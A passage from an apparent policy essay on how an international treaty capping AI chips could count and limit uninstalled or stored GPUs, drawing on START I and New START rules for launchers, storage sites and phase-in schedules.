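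A limit would also have to cover unassembled hardware and chips held abroad. START I treated the first stage of a missile as the whole missile when an owner stored its missiles in stages. A chip treaty could similarly count a GPU whether it was in a rack, in a tray or loose in a box, so that nobody could avoid the limit by postponing final assembly. Location is harder to handle, because American companies own chips all over the world, whereas New START barred both countries from basing their weapons abroad. A treaty would have to specify whether the H200s in Hong Kong counted against China because they were there, or against the United States if Nvidia still owned them.

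The clock should not stop the first time a rack is powered up, because some racks have already run in factory tests. A treaty might instead require a rack to run for 30 days in a row. An owner could still get around that rule by rotating racks through a small hall. A hall with 10 megawatts for servers can run about 5,000 GB300 GPUs. If each rack ran for a month and then went back into storage for six, the owner could keep about 30,000 more GPUs in storage at any time without exceeding a six-month limit. To prevent this, the limit should apply to the total time each chip spends in storage over its life.

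START I counted most launchers as if they always contained a missile. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, empty silos counted as deployed long after the Peacekeeper missiles had left service. Some submarine missiles in bunkers counted as deployed while others next to them did not. New START counted only launchers that held a missile. A chip treaty would repeat START I's mistake if it counted racks as installed because their owner had reserved a hall for them.

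Proposals for verifying AI agreements have focused on chips in data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirm that evaluations of a model are genuine. None of these goals is to limit stored chips, but the method for locating chips would cover stored ones, because inspectors would find each chip once, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the plants that make them, and then keep track of it.

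Inspectors could track chips by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. They could do the same at a warehouse. Chips could also prove their own location, for example by how quickly they answer servers around the world. But a chip in a crate has no power and can't answer, so this method would not work for the chips that a storage limit covers. For those, inspectors would have to rely on cameras, seals and serial numbers at declared depots.

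Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because a developer could train one model across many small sites. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one too small to worry about by itself. Any exemption for small owners would have the same problem. The racks Amazon expected in August 2026 held about 90,000 GPUs, so 18 companies with an exemption of 5,000 each could have held all of them without declaring any.

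### How generous the ceiling should be

Advocates of a tight ceiling would point out that a country could install its remaining chips if a treaty broke down. If 24% of its chips were not in service, installing them all would raise its running computing power by 32%. At the 40% reached at the peak of the delay, the increase would be 67%. At New START's 12.5%, it would be only 14%.

How fast stored chips could be installed depends on where they are. Kristensen reports that the American missile force had a small reserve it could install quickly, with 50 empty silos that the Air Force "kept warm" and 50 non-deployed missiles it could load if necessary. Racks in a depot near a finished hall with spare power could also be installed quickly.

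Most stored racks are not in that position, because they have nowhere to run. Installing the 6.9 million H100e held at the peak of the delay would take about 5 gigawatts of server power if they were all GB300s, roughly five times the capacity Microsoft says it added in one quarter of 2026. A government that broke the treaty would have no quick way to supply that much power, but it could get more computing power from the same electricity by replacing older chips with stored ones in halls that already had liquid cooling.

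New START dealt with spare missiles by limiting launchers, which left few places to load them. The equivalent for chips would be a limit on empty data center halls that have power. Such a limit would backfire by keeping more chips in storage for longer, because owners need those halls to install them.

The argument for a loose ceiling is that companies that own chips can prevent few of the delays in installing them. Utilities run late with grid connections, developers miss handover dates, manufacturers ship faulty racks, and a government can ban exports between the sale of a chip and its delivery. A tight ceiling would put owners in breach when they were least able to comply. Their only remedies would be to sell the chips, install them somewhere unsuitable or destroy them.

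False alarms would also make the treaty less useful. If every country with fast-growing holdings broke a 12.5% ceiling in ordinary years, a breach would no longer be a sign that a country was preparing to leave. Governments might stop reacting to breaches, or one might use a breach caused by a rival's delayed substation as an excuse to withdraw.

The nuclear treaties had a procedure for problems that arose in good faith. New START created a commission to settle disputes between the two sides, and a country that expected its actions to look ambiguous had to take steps to clear them up, which could include giving information in advance. A declared exception for a late data center would serve much the same purpose. It would be more useful to the other side if the owner filed it before the racks arrived than after inspectors had found them.

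A government that worried mainly about secret stockpiles would gain more from rules on where chips are stored than from a lower ceiling, even though the case for a tight ceiling is stronger when chips could be hidden. An honest owner can keep every stored chip at a declared depot, however late its data center is, while a low ceiling on declared chips does nothing about undeclared ones. Until holdings stop growing, a generous allowance at a short list of inspected sites is therefore the better choice. Nuclear treaties provide a precedent. START I limited the number of storage and repair facilities, and New START required both sides to list the sites where missiles could be.

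### Storage under a cap on all chips

The stocks of 2024 to 2026 built up during a boom. A treaty that capped all chips would end the boom for countries that reached the cap, and their deliveries would fall to the number needed for replacement. If they replaced one fifth of their chips each year and new chips waited three months to be installed, about 5% of their chips would be waiting in normal times, and about 10% at the peak of the same six-month delay. New START's 12.5% allowance would then be enough.

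Companies would also have less reason to hoard chips under a binding cap. Amazon took racks early because rivals were competing for the same supply. With a cap, each rack in a warehouse would use up allowance that a running rack could have filled, so the owner would give up computing power as well as pay for storage.

Owners could start replacing chips faster, though. If the cap counted chips instead of computing power, they would want to swap old chips for the newest ones as fast as possible. If they replaced a third of their chips each year, about 8% would be waiting to be installed in normal times and 17% during the delay. A cap measured in H100e would remove most of that incentive, but owners would still replace chips to save electricity.

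The limit would also have to allow for old chips that owners have removed but still hold. Kristensen notes that the missiles in Utah in 2012 included 58 Peacekeepers that the Air Force had retired between 2003 and 2005 but not destroyed. They still appeared in the treaty data. If owners took three months to sell or destroy the chips they removed, those chips would add another 5% of holdings to the stock in storage, the same amount as the new chips waiting to be installed. The treaty would also need an agreed way to prove that an owner had destroyed a chip.

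The hardest period would be the one before the cap took effect. Buyers who expected a limit on new chips would have a strong reason to order as many as they could while it was still legal, and the chips would arrive faster than anyone could build data halls for them. Stocks of uninstalled chips could then exceed any seen in the boom. START I phased in its main limits over seven years, with lower ceilings after three, five and seven years. A chip treaty could also lower its storage limit in stages, for example by allowing 40% of holdings to be uninstalled when it came into force and 15% once growth had slowed. Seven years would be too long, since several generations of chips would be released and replaced in that time, but a country with unfinished data centers could not comply immediately.
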